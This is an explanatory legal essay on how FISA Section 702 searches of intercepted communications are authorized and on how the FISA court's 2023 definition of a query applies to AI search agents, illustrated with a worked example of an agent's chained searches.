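# Judicial Authorization of AI-Generated Searches in Surveillance Databases

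## How US law authorizes searches of intelligence databases

US intelligence agencies keep large databases of intercepted communications, including emails, phone calls, chat messages, and records of who contacted whom. Analysts search them by name, phone number or other term. Judicial authorization is a judge's permission for a particular search or for the rules that govern searches in general. In foreign-intelligence work, this permission comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court), a mostly secret court that Congress created in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).

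Permission for a search normally comes in advance, which lawyers call "ex ante authorization." This practice developed around searches that people planned and carried out at human speed. An AI system can now turn one request into a series of searches, read the results and write further searches from them, faster than a judge could read an application for any one of them. What advance approval can do about this depends first on what it consists of, and it is usually measured against the ordinary police warrant.

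### What a warrant requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and sets conditions for a warrant, a judge's written order allowing a search. Officers must swear to facts that amount to probable cause, and the warrant must specify the place they will search and what they will seize. The Supreme Court has long required that whoever issues the warrant also be neutral.

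*Johnson v. United States* (1948) shows clearly why the person who authorizes a search should be neutral. Police in Seattle smelled burning opium outside a hotel room and entered without a warrant. The Supreme Court accepted that the smell might have persuaded a magistrate to issue one, but it still threw out the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that officers who are trying to catch somebody should not decide whether their own evidence is good enough to justify a search.

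Probable cause requires much less than proof. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described it as a "fair probability" that a search of a particular place will turn up evidence of a crime. Its main function is to require officers to have a reason before they search. An officer who is only curious has no reason to give a judge, and cannot justify the search afterwards by what it finds.

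The requirement that a warrant contain a particular description was a response to the general warrants and writs of assistance of the eighteenth century, which let British officials search almost any house they liked. The description limits officers to what the judge had grounds to allow, and it lets another judge later compare what they did with what was authorized. The requirement assumes that an officer can state, before starting, what the search is for and where it will go.

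### Orders for a single target

For much of the twentieth century, presidents ordered wiretaps in the name of national security without going to a judge. In the 1970s, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the executive branch had spied on people in the United States because of their political views. The Supreme Court had expressly left open whether foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the country needed a warrant. The Congressional Research Service, in *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), describes FISA as a response to both the abuses and the legal uncertainty.

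The Chief Justice of the United States picks the FISA court's eleven judges from sitting federal district judges. They serve for up to seven years and normally decide applications alone. When the government loses, it can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which has three other judges.

The court's original job was to rule on one target at a time. An application needs the Attorney General's approval, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what must go into it:

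- the target's identity, if the government knows it, or else a description
- a sworn statement of the facts behind the belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the places the government wants to monitor
- a description of the information the government wants and the types of communications it will monitor
- the length of time the surveillance will last
- procedures for limiting what the agencies gather about Americans

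The judge must then find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses, or is about to use, those places.

This is close to a warrant, with a neutral judge and a particular description, but probable cause here concerns who the target is rather than whether a search will produce evidence of a crime.

The procedure is also one-sided, because only the government appears before the judge. That is true of ordinary warrants too, but a criminal defendant can usually obtain the police's sworn statement later and challenge it in open court. Most FISA targets never learn that an order existed, and those who do seldom see the application. Since 2015 the court has been able to bring in outside lawyers (*amici curiae*, "friends of the court") to argue points the government might not raise. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of 2024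 requires the court to appoint such lawyers when it reviews the yearly submissions described next, according to the government's summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*.

### Yearly approval under Section 702

The FISA court's other form of advance approval began as a way to avoid individual orders. In January 2007 the court let the government decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link one party in a communication to Al Qaeda or an affiliated group. When the government sought to renew the order in May, the court took over that decision and required an application for each target. The Bush administration objected that individual orders took "considerable resources" and had created an "intelligence gap". Congress responded with a temporary statute that August and with Section 702 of FISA in July 2008. The government's objection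 to case-by-case review by judges therefore predates Section 702 and arose when people still did the searching.

Section 702 covers foreigners abroad who use American communications services. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence may jointly authorize the targeting of people whom they reasonably believe to be outside the country, for up to a year at a time, in order to acquire foreign intelligence. They first send the FISA court a certification. This is a sworn statement that a significant purpose of the collection is foreign intelligence and that the collection respects the statute's limits. Three sets of rules also need the court's approval:

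- *Targeting procedures* must be reasonably designed to keep collection to people abroad and to avoid messages that officials know to be wholly domestic.
- *Minimization procedures* limit what the agencies may gather, keep and pass on about Americans.
- *Querying procedures* govern searches of the data once the agencies have it, and must be consistent with the Fourth Amendment.

The court either approves the package or orders the government to fix it. In an emergency, the two officials may start collecting before they file, but they must file within seven days.

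No judge approves individual targets. A certification does not have to identify the specific facilities or places where collection will happen, and agency analysts choose the accounts under the approved rules. In its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimated 349,823 targets for 2025, up about a fifth from 291,824 in 2024.

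Like a warrant, Section 702 requires a neutral judge, but it drops most of a warrant's other requirements. The government need not show probable cause about any target, and the judge reviews a method for choosing people rather than a description of one person. The legal defense of this arrangement rests on who the targets are. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad from an American search, and Section 702 forbids the agencies to target Americans. That defense is incomplete because foreigners abroad also write to Americans.

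### How Americans' messages enter the data

Suppose an agency targets the email account of an engineer in another country who has a cousin in Ohio. The agency directs the American company that runs the account to hand over the engineer's messages, including any exchanged with the cousin. Agencies call their collection of the cousin's emails *incidental collection*. It is neither a mistake nor a violation of the rules, although nobody has shown a judge a reason to read the cousin's mail.

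The statute includes several limits meant to keep the agencies from using it to spy on Americans. They may not target a "US person", meaning a citizen, a permanent resident, or certain American companies and associations. They also may not target a foreigner when their real purpose is to watch a particular person in the United States, or collect messages that merely mention a target without being to or from one. The agencies once collected such messages, and RISAA barred them from resuming. None of these limits applies to the cousin's emails, because the engineer is a genuine target.

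The protection for those emails is minimization. FISA defines it as procedures reasonably designed to limit the collection and retention of private information about Americans, and to prevent its spread, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. These procedures set who may see raw messages, how long an agency may keep them, and when a report must leave out an American's name. Because the limits depend on the need for foreign intelligence, agencies have considerable discretion. It is also hard to judge how much of the stored data the rules must cover. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lack of figures on incidental collection was one of the complaints Congress heard before it passed RISAA.

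Searching the stored data is a separate step, and often a different person does it for a different reason. Some months after the collection, an analyst who has never heard of the engineer might search for the cousin's address. The agency justified collecting the emails by its interest in a foreigner abroad, and that justification does not address the analyst's interest in an American at home. If the government had wanted to read the cousin's mail from the start, it would have needed an individual order.

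Congress only gradually began to regulate searches of stored communications as a separate step. The original 2008 statute did not require separate querying procedures. A 2017 reauthorization act added that requirement, along with a duty to record each US-person term used in a search. The U.S. Code defines a "query" as the use of terms to retrieve stored communications. It requires FBI staff to get approval within the bureau before they search for an American, but it does not require a judge's approval for each search, an omission that Congress has been fighting over.

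### Who watches the process

The FISA court keeps authority over the procedures it has approved and can hold officials in contempt. The Justice Department's National Security Division reviews every decision to target someone under Section 702, and it must review every FBI search for a US person within 180 days. ODNI publishes yearly statistics and, with the Attorney General, reviews the court's significant opinions for public release. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency, examines how counterterrorism programs affect privacy and published reports on Section 702 in 2014 and 2023. Congress receives regular reports on the FBI's searches, and it has always given Section 702 an expiration date, so the agencies must ask Congress to renew it.

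### The lapse of June 2026 and the fight over renewal

RISAA had set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026, and Congress extended it only briefly, in two steps. After Republican defections defeated a five-year and an 18-month extension that month, the House passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191. The bill had no warrant rule for searches, as Nextgov reported in *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). It came with a ban on a central-bank digital currency, a provision that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had already ruled out. On April 30, hours before another deadline, Congress passed the second short extension, for 45 days, according to Michigan Public (2026).

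Democrats who had supported Section 702 turned against renewing it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to lead ODNI. The dispute had little to do with search rules. In *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin* (2026), released by Katherine Clark's office, the party's House leaders objected that Pulte had no relevant national security experience and said they could not vote for an extension without significant reforms. In *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), the Senate Republican Leader's office cited a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the authority would increase the risk to American forces. Section 702 lapsed on June 12.

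Section 702 collection continued after the statute expired because a transition rule in the 2008 act keeps any order or directive in force until its own expiry date. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the FISA court approved a new one-year certification in March 2026. The rules that currently govern searches of Section 702 data rest on that order, which is still secret. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the government in the spring to publish it within 15 days.

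The Congressional Research Service thinks the legal position of companies that receive directives has changed little. They can still challenge a directive before the FISA court, the government can still ask the court to enforce one, and the companies keep their protection from lawsuits. The court set a precedent in 2008, after the temporary statute of 2007 had expired, when it ruled that it could still compel a company to obey a directive from before the expiry.

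The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections has added time pressure to the debate over renewing Section 702. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, signed the June statement against renewal without reform. He now wants Congress to act before the new members arrive, because "a very different 702" would emerge next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Warner takes the same side. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, said that real reform had never felt so close (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Both camps seem to expect the next Congress to be friendlier to a warrant rule, which suggests that the timing matters as much as the text.

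The most likely vehicle for Section 702 is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. The House approved its version in July, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's office in *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a common text. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach Section 702 to the bill. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 26 other organizations opposed the idea in a November 12 letter to congressional leaders, which the group announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The negotiators had not settled the question as of November 18. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news report from December 4, described it as still open.

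The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the certification expires on March 17, 2027. If Congress has not passed legislation by then, the government will generally have to seek an individual order for each target. The Bush administration found that arrangement unworkable in 2007, and last year's list had nearly 350,000 targets.

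## How an AI system searches a database

FISA's definition of a query depends on the use of terms. It fits a search in which an analyst types a name and software finds the messages that contain it, but it fits less well when software searches for messages by meaning or when an AI system takes a question and writes the queries itself.

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency wants to know who helped Kestrin Devices, a fictional foreign company, obtain advanced computer chips that US export rules bar it from buying. The agency holds a large store of intercepted messages, some to or from Americans.

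### Matching typed terms

In the oldest method, software indexes the stored messages before anyone searches them. The index lists each term with the messages that contain it, much as the index at the back of a book lists page numbers. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review* about Section 702 and AI, calls this a lexical index. When the analyst types "Kestrin Devices", the software looks up both words and finds the messages listed under both. It then scores those messages, usually giving rare words more weight than common ones, and puts the highest scores at the top.

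This kind of search is fairly easy to supervise because the log records the typed term, which shows whom or what the analyst was looking for. If no message contains the term, the search returns nothing. But people do not always use the expected words. If a smuggler writes "our friends up north" instead of "Kestrin", the analyst has to think of that phrase to find the message.

### Searching by meaning

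Semantic search can find a message that shares no words with the query. It relies on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text. Such a model can turn any piece of text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers often hundreds or thousands long. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for every stored message in advance and keeps the results in a separate index. When a query arrives, the software computes its embedding and looks for the messages whose embeddings are closest.

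A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query *q* and a message *d*, it is

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, so a message cannot score well just because its numbers are large.

Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, and that the query "hiding the final buyer of a shipment" became (0.8, 0.6, 0). The message "put my brother's firm on the forms instead" might become (0.6, 0.8, 0), and "lunch on Friday?" might become (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each list has length 1, so the score equals the top of the fraction. The message about the brother's firm scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the lunch message scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The search ranks the message about the brother's firm first, although it mentions neither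 a buyer nor a shipment.

Semantic search scores every message, even an irrelevant one about lunch, so it has no natural equivalent of "no match". Whoever runs the system has to set a cutoff, such as the 100 closest messages. Changing the cutoff changes how many people's messages come back, even when the query stays the same. Modern search engines often run term matching and semantic search side by side and merge the results.

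### A search agent at work

A search agent uses these methods as tools. A person gives it a request in ordinary language. A language model writes the first queries, reads the results and uses them to write further queries, until it has enough for an answer or reaches a limit. Many people ask questions that need this kind of search. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test for such agents, started from 96,147 questions that people had put to a chatbot with web search. A language model classed 44,019 of them as needing several rounds of searching, analysis and a written report.

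Some systems divide the work among several models. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) tested a design in which one model splits the request into queries, each with an instruction on how to analyze the results. Other models run the searches in parallel, read the results and summarize them. The first model then writes its report from the summaries.

In the chip case, the analyst types "Who helped Kestrin Devices obtain restricted chips?" An agent might then issue these twelve queries:

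| | What the agent searches for | Method | Where the terms came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kestrin Devices | Terms | Analyst |
| 2 | Kestrin Devices, with "GPU" or "accelerator" | Terms | Analyst and model |
| 3 | Three other spellings of Kestrin | Terms | Model |
| 4 | Part numbers of five restricted chips | Terms | Model |
| 5 | Messages about hiding a shipment's final buyer | Meaning | Model |
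| 6 | Bellmar Freight | Terms | Result of query 2 |
| 7 | Email address of Bellmar's shipping manager | Terms | Result of query 6 |
| 8 | An invoice number | Terms | Result of query 7 |
| 9 | Messages that resemble the email with the invoice | Meaning | Result of query 7 |
| 10 | Email address of Dana Reyes | Terms | Result of query 8 |
| 11 | Dana Reyes and Bellmar Freight, with "end user" | Terms | Results of queries 2 and 8, and model |
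| 12 | Messages about payments to sales staff at chip distributors | Meaning | Model |

Query 2 returns a message about a delivery by Bellmar Freight, a company in a third country. Bellmar's messages lead to its shipping manager, whose mail contains an invoice. The invoice number leads to Dana Reyes, an American who sells chips for a distributor in Texas.

The analyst's words appear in only two of the twelve queries. Query 10 is a US-person query about Reyes, whom the analyst had never heard of. Nothing the agent read before query 10 shows whether Reyes was Bellmar's accomplice or Bellmar had lied to her about the buyer.

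### What an approver would face

Researchers have measured AI agents making about a dozen queries per task. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) ran an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent 18 times each in October 2026. The OpenAI agent issued 247 queries, about 14 per run, and the Anthropic agent issued 203, about 11 per run. *OffSeeker* (2026) reported an average of 11.2 tool calls (searches and similar steps) per question on computer-generated research questions.

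The number of searches varies a great deal with the task and the settings. In *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026), a conventional agent averaged 9.1 search requests on one set of 300 questions and 43.5 on 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test that asks for hard-to-find facts. *SciExplore* (2026) found that a light search model made fewer than two searches per question, while agents built for deep research searched more and did better. *DeepStress* (2026) found that agents built on GPT models search much more at high reasoning effort, and that they generally search more when the documents they retrieve are worse. These tests did not use intercepted messages, but the *DeepStress* result suggests that an agent might need more searches in a database where most messages are irrelevant to the question.

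An operator can cap the number of searches an agent runs. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) limited three agents to 15 tool calls per question. The operator also needs to define what the cap counts, because one search by the OpenAI agent in the October experiment could contain several queries, which the experiment counted separately.

A cap also doesn't show an approver what the queries will be. Before the agent starts reading, a model could list queries 1 to 5, and perhaps 12, but queries 6 to 11 depend on what the earlier searches find. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) found that harder questions take more searches and lead agents along more variable paths. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tested 12 models on 203 tasks, ran every task three times because an agent's path differs from one run to the next. The same request could lead to Dana Reyes one day and somebody else another. Each step outward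 can also bring in more people, as it did when the NSA followed phone records from one number to the next.

The agencies' querying rules call for a factual justification before a search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* expresses doubt that current AI systems could supply one without first reading protected information. The chip case supports this, because the only reason to search for Reyes is in the messages that query 8 returned.

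Search terms that come from the model itself are a separate problem. *SciExplore* describes agents that draw a likely answer from their training and then search mainly to confirm or reject it. In the chip case, such an agent might start with the name of an American distributor from an old smuggling prosecution. Neither the analyst nor any message would have mentioned the distributor, and the log would record its name without the reason the agent chose it.

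Queries 5, 9 and 12 do not name anyone. Query 9 has no typed term, since the software searches with the embedding of a message it has already found. A US-person query is one whose terms identify an American, so none of the three would qualify, even if most of the messages they returned belonged to Americans. An approver could judge whether the purpose was legitimate but could not tell from the wording whose mail a query would return.

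Finally, the software reads far more than the analyst does. Each search in the *Programmatic Search Agents* tests returned about 20 documents, or roughly 870 per question on BrowseComp-Plus. At 20 documents per search, the twelve chip queries would return about 240 messages, and the analyst might see a one-page answer that cites five. The FISA court has had to consider whether this kind of machine reading has legal significance by itself. A person who checks only the answer will not see the messages of people it leaves out.

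### What is public about the agencies' use of AI

US intelligence agencies use language models for analysis. Whether they use them to search Section 702 data is not public.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. The intended uses included military intelligence, according to contract records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The Pentagon oversees the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects and analyzes foreign communications. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has confirmed that national security agencies use the company's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis.

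The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that AI can assemble such scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. He made this argument in February 2026, during a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes", including intelligence collection, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

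The talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge has since found the label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed briefs in the case. The judge left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

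Anthropic's restriction did not exclude Section 702 data. Amodei's statement supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited New York Times reporting that the Pentagon wanted to analyze bulk commercial data about Americans. Anthropic offered instead to let the NSA use its technology on classified FISA material. Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, objected in *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026) that this material includes the messages of a great many Americans, and argued that officials could type a prompt in place of a logged and justified query. The group is right about the data, but its argument about prompts is a prediction, because an offer to supply software does not establish that the NSA used it this way.

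Later reports point to other uses. In April, two sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, though it was unclear for what. In June, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) described Anthropic engineers helping the NSA with cyber operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cited a New York Times report that a contract then nearing completion would bar the model from processing Americans' data. Such a clause would be hard to apply to Section 702 data, which mixes Americans' messages with those of foreigners.

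Officials have described their plans in general terms. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all models", according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. ExecutiveGov quoted Kosiba as saying that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output. If that check covers only the output, it would miss the queries that produced it. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to finish tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

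The claim that language models already help search Section 702 data is an inference. The FISA court approved automated tools for the NSA in 2023 and the CIA in 2024, in heavily redacted opinions. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that these tools probably resemble a search engine built on a language model. It points out that the CIA's tool processes data on arrival and returns nothing until an analyst submits a query. An ordinary keyword index works the same way, so this description does not show that the tool uses a language model.

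Official reviews have not filled the gap. In October 2022, inspectors general finished a report on the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence, the collection and analysis of intercepted signals. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, complained in a records request that the government had not released a declassified version. In April 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4402* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to describe every AI system with access to raw FISA data and to publish an unclassified version of the descriptions. They would also have to notify Congress and the FISA court before giving any new system access. For each existing system they had already reported, they would have to say whether the court had issued an opinion on its use.

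## When machine processing counts as a query

The approval rules for searching Section 702 data apply only to queries. Before running one, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not overly broad and record a reason based on facts. At the NSA, an analyst who wants to search for an American also needs permission from the agency's lawyers, as *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains. Software that translates, labels or sorts the collected messages without running a query does not have to meet these requirements. The rules therefore apply to a search agent only at the steps that are queries.

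### The statutory definition

FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms to retrieve" the raw contents or "noncontents" of stored communications. Information is raw, or "unminimized", until somebody has removed or masked the details about Americans. Noncontents are facts about a message, such as its sender, recipient and time.

The communications must also be "of or concerning" US persons. Under NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2023), a message concerns an American if it discusses or mentions one, unless it reveals only public information. In the chip case, an email between two employees of Bellmar Freight about Dana Reyes would qualify, although no American wrote or received it. The NSA's and CIA's querying procedures drop this condition and cover searches of any raw Section 702 information.

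That leaves two conditions that matter for AI. The searcher must use terms, and the terms must retrieve something. A dispute over the word "retrieve" reached the FISA court in 2023.

### What the NSA calls processing

Software has to make messages readable and index them before anyone can search them. If those steps counted as queries, an analyst would need a reason to search a message before it was searchable. ODNI makes this point in *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) and gives labeling and indexing as examples.

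In March 2023 the NSA asked the court to approve amended procedures that put such work outside the definition of a query. They define processing as whatever is needed to make raw information readable, plus any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. Two exceptions follow:

- *Human inspection.* An action is not processing if it "presents information for human inspection".
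- *Affirmative use.* An action is not processing if, without human inspection, it "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

The exceptions do most to limit what counts as processing, because the verbs in the main definition are so broad. A search for messages about smuggling, for example, identifies the messages that concern smuggling. Without the exceptions, the NSA could have described almost any automated search as processing.

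An action that falls under an exception is a query only if it also uses terms to retrieve something. An analyst who shows a colleague a printout of last week's results is presenting information for human inspection but is not running a new search. Only the minimization procedures govern what happens to that printout.

The phrase "affirmative use" is the hardest part to apply. The NSA's minimization procedures define "consent" and "publicly available information" but not this phrase. They separately exempt work needed to "create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" of the systems that process or store the data. An agency building an AI tool on intercepted messages might rely on this exemption, but its staff would have to keep any departure from the other rules as small as practicable.

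### The fight over "retrieve"

FISA has no exception for processing. If the statute treated labeling a message as a query, the NSA could not exempt it by rewriting its own procedures. The court therefore had to decide what the statute covers, which took about fifteen pages of its April 11, 2023 opinion.

The government argued that a system retrieves nothing until it delivers something to a person. It compared this to valet parking, where a car counts as retrieved when the attendant brings it back to the driver. An outside lawyer whom the court appointed as an adviser disputed this reading.

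The garage analogy has a gap, because an attendant who takes a car out to run an errand has fetched it even if the owner never sees it leave. Software can likewise find a message, draw a conclusion from it and act on that conclusion before any analyst reads it. On the government's reading, no query would have occurred, and nobody would have needed a reason for the search.

The court rejected the argument. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the court treated retrieval as inseparable from the query, so that everything from the search terms to the results is a single act. It also considered the purpose of the querying rules, which is to protect Americans from unreasonable intrusions into their communications. The court acknowledged that Congress had focused on the moment when a person reads a message. But it found that automated analysis could "significantly disadvantage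 U.S. persons" without anyone reading anything, for example if an algorithm adds an American to a no-fly list. Under this reasoning, it makes no difference whether a person or a program examines the results.

The court still approved the NSA's change, because the NSA's text did not depend on the government's argument. Under the two exceptions, automated actions that show messages to people or use them could still count as queries. "Processing" then covered only work that puts raw data into "queryable forms", and the court considered that information inert until somebody retrieves it.

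The ruling approves less than the government's argument would have allowed. An agency that relies on it to defend an automated search must show that its software only prepares data. Showing that no human saw the results is not enough.

The court's constitutional analysis took only about two pages. To decide whether a Section 702 search is reasonable, the court weighs the intrusion on privacy against the government's interest. It considered machine processing much less intrusive than human reading and said that processing might even protect privacy. Software that filters messages first could leave fewer for analysts to read. The law professor David Pozen has described the reverse, in which tight limits on electronic sorting push agencies toward more invasive methods later.

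In the same part of the opinion, the court described a person's reading of private messages as a substantial intrusion, but found it reasonable when the agency had collected the messages properly and a query that met the legal standard had returned them. The constitutional defense of reading the cousin's email therefore depends partly on the query rules. If a system could bring that email to an analyst without a query, this defense would no longer cover it.

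### Smaller datasets and travel vetting

The court also considered a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool of raw messages. It found that the system does not run queries, because it neither shows messages to people nor makes affirmative use of them. Analysts must still submit an ordinary query to see the contents of a smaller dataset. The court noted that these datasets are less likely than the larger pool to contain information about Americans.

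That last finding applies to only one system. Other software could build a dataset with a higher proportion of Americans than the pool it came from, for example by gathering every message sent to a US address. The ruling's reasoning about retrieval would apply to both systems, but its reassurance about privacy would apply only to the first.

A search can count as a query without falling under the ordinary query rules. In the same opinion, the court approved NSA queries that check foreigners for links to international terrorism when they apply to travel to the United States or for an immigration benefit, and those queries follow their own rules. The court had appointed a lawyer, Amy Jeffress, in an earlier round of certifications to advise it on the Fourth Amendment questions that such vetting raised, according to Georgetown Law's *Document Links*. An agency that wants to run automated searches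 on a large scale could therefore ask the court for a special rule instead of arguing that its searches are processing. This would be more candid and would give the judge something specific to approve.

### The CIA's tool

A year later the court applied the same reasoning to the CIA. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* describes "a new capability" meant to help the agency's staff get through large volumes of information. Judge Anthony Trenga approved it on April 4, 2024.

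The court found that the tool's processing of incoming data is not itself a query, because the tool retrieves nothing until an analyst submits a query that meets the rules. Analysts can choose whether to use the tool for a given query, and when they do, it returns only information related to the query's terms.

The CIA's 2019 procedures don't define processing, but the court found that the tool would have met the NSA's definition and approved it. In effect, the court turned the 2023 distinction from part of one agency's rules into an interpretation of the statute, which any agency can rely on if its tool qualifies.

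ODNI (2024) reported that the government proposed no changes that year to any agency's procedures except additions to the FBI's querying rules. Those additions did not address AI or automation. The CIA's written rules were the same before and after it adopted the tool. The court could consider the tool only because it also examines how agencies carry out their procedures, and for that it depends largely on what the government reports.

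### Can a machine invade privacy?

The court found processing less intrusive than human reading but did not explain why. Most legal scholars who have written about the question think a computer cannot invade privacy by itself. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued this in a 2005 newspaper article. Matthew Tokson argued in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that the harm comes from exposure to another person who can judge and socially punish us. Bruce Boyden considers a computer at most a tool people use to spy on others.

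Ordinary experience supports the view that a machine can process a private message without invading anyone's privacy. Spam filters scan people's email, and hardly anyone feels that this exposes their secrets. If machine handling alone invaded privacy, the servers that deliver email would invade it too.

In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that a search of digital data occurs when information reaches a human observer. He says courts should look at the whole process, from the query through the scan to the output, and ask what facts the result reveals, openly or by implication. If a program scans a million messages for one phone number and finds nothing, the person running it learns only that the number is not there.

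Kerr leaves AI out of the analysis because it is difficult to see how such a system reaches its results. This is consistent with Kerr's own reasoning. A person who reads a phone number match knows exactly which fact it reveals, but when a language model returns a message as relevant to smuggling, the result may reveal an inference about the sender that no single line of the message contains.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that the test should be observability, even for AI. It accepts that machines can harm people with no human involved, as in the no-fly example and in automated content moderation and high-frequency trading. But it points out that people can observe that someone is on a no-fly list. It treats information inside an automated system as inert and argues that the law should look closely at any action that moves it out. Crossing the observability threshold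 brings scrutiny but does not make the search unreasonable.

This test works well for an index but is less clear for a search agent, because it depends on where the automated system ends. If the system ends at the database, every message passed to the agent has left it, and every search the agent runs deserves scrutiny. If the agent is part of the system, nothing leaves until the analyst reads the answer, and the test starts to resemble the argument the government lost in 2023.

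The note takes the stricter position that AI processes probably cannot extend beyond the racks of database servers and that human analysts must run the queries. The court's reasoning does not quite require this, because it subjects automated retrieval to the query rules. Those rules would exclude a model only if it could not meet them, for instance because it could not supply a factual reason in advance.

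Fewer legal scholars argue that machine review is itself an intrusion, but language models have strengthened their case. A language model can identify who is having an affair or is short of money and record that conclusion for anyone with access to retrieve later, whereas a spam filter only scores a message and doesn't retain its contents. People who know that such a system reads their mail have reason to write more carefully, even if no analyst ever opens it. The software's results also determine whom analysts notice. Emily Berman, who has written about database searches and the Fourth Amendment, thinks the problem arises when the government singles out an individual for scrutiny. Berman was contrasting this with data that sits unread on a server, but an AI agent that searches for Dana Reyes has singled her out before any analyst knows her name.

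The court's 2023 test lies between the two positions. It treats machine reading as harmless when the machine only prepares data, and as equivalent to human reading once the machine uses what it has read. This seems the best available answer to the privacy question, although it depends heavily on telling preparation from use.

### The chip search, step by step

In the chip case, the analyst asked one question about Kestrin Devices, and the agent ran twelve searches before it wrote an answer. The court's reasoning gives a fairly clear result for most of the work:

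| Step | What happens | Result under the court's test |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing and embedding | Software prepares every message on arrival | Processing |
| The analyst's question | The model plans its searches | Not a query until a search runs |
| Searches 1–4, 6–8, 10 and 11 | Names, numbers and addresses bring raw messages to the model | Queries |
| Searches 5 and 12 | A written description brings in messages with a similar meaning | Probably queries |
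| Search 9 | An email's embedding brings in similar emails | Unclear |
| Reading results and choosing leads | The model picks out Bellmar, the invoice and Reyes | Affirmative use, so not processing |
| The answer | The analyst reads a page that cites five messages | Human inspection, so not processing |

Under the reading the government proposed in 2023, the whole job might have contained one retrieval, at the end, when five messages reached the analyst. Under the court's reading, at least nine of the searches are queries because the agent uses their results for intelligence analysis, even though no person reads most of those results. Searches 10 and 11 both name an American, so the extra rules for US-person queries apply to them.

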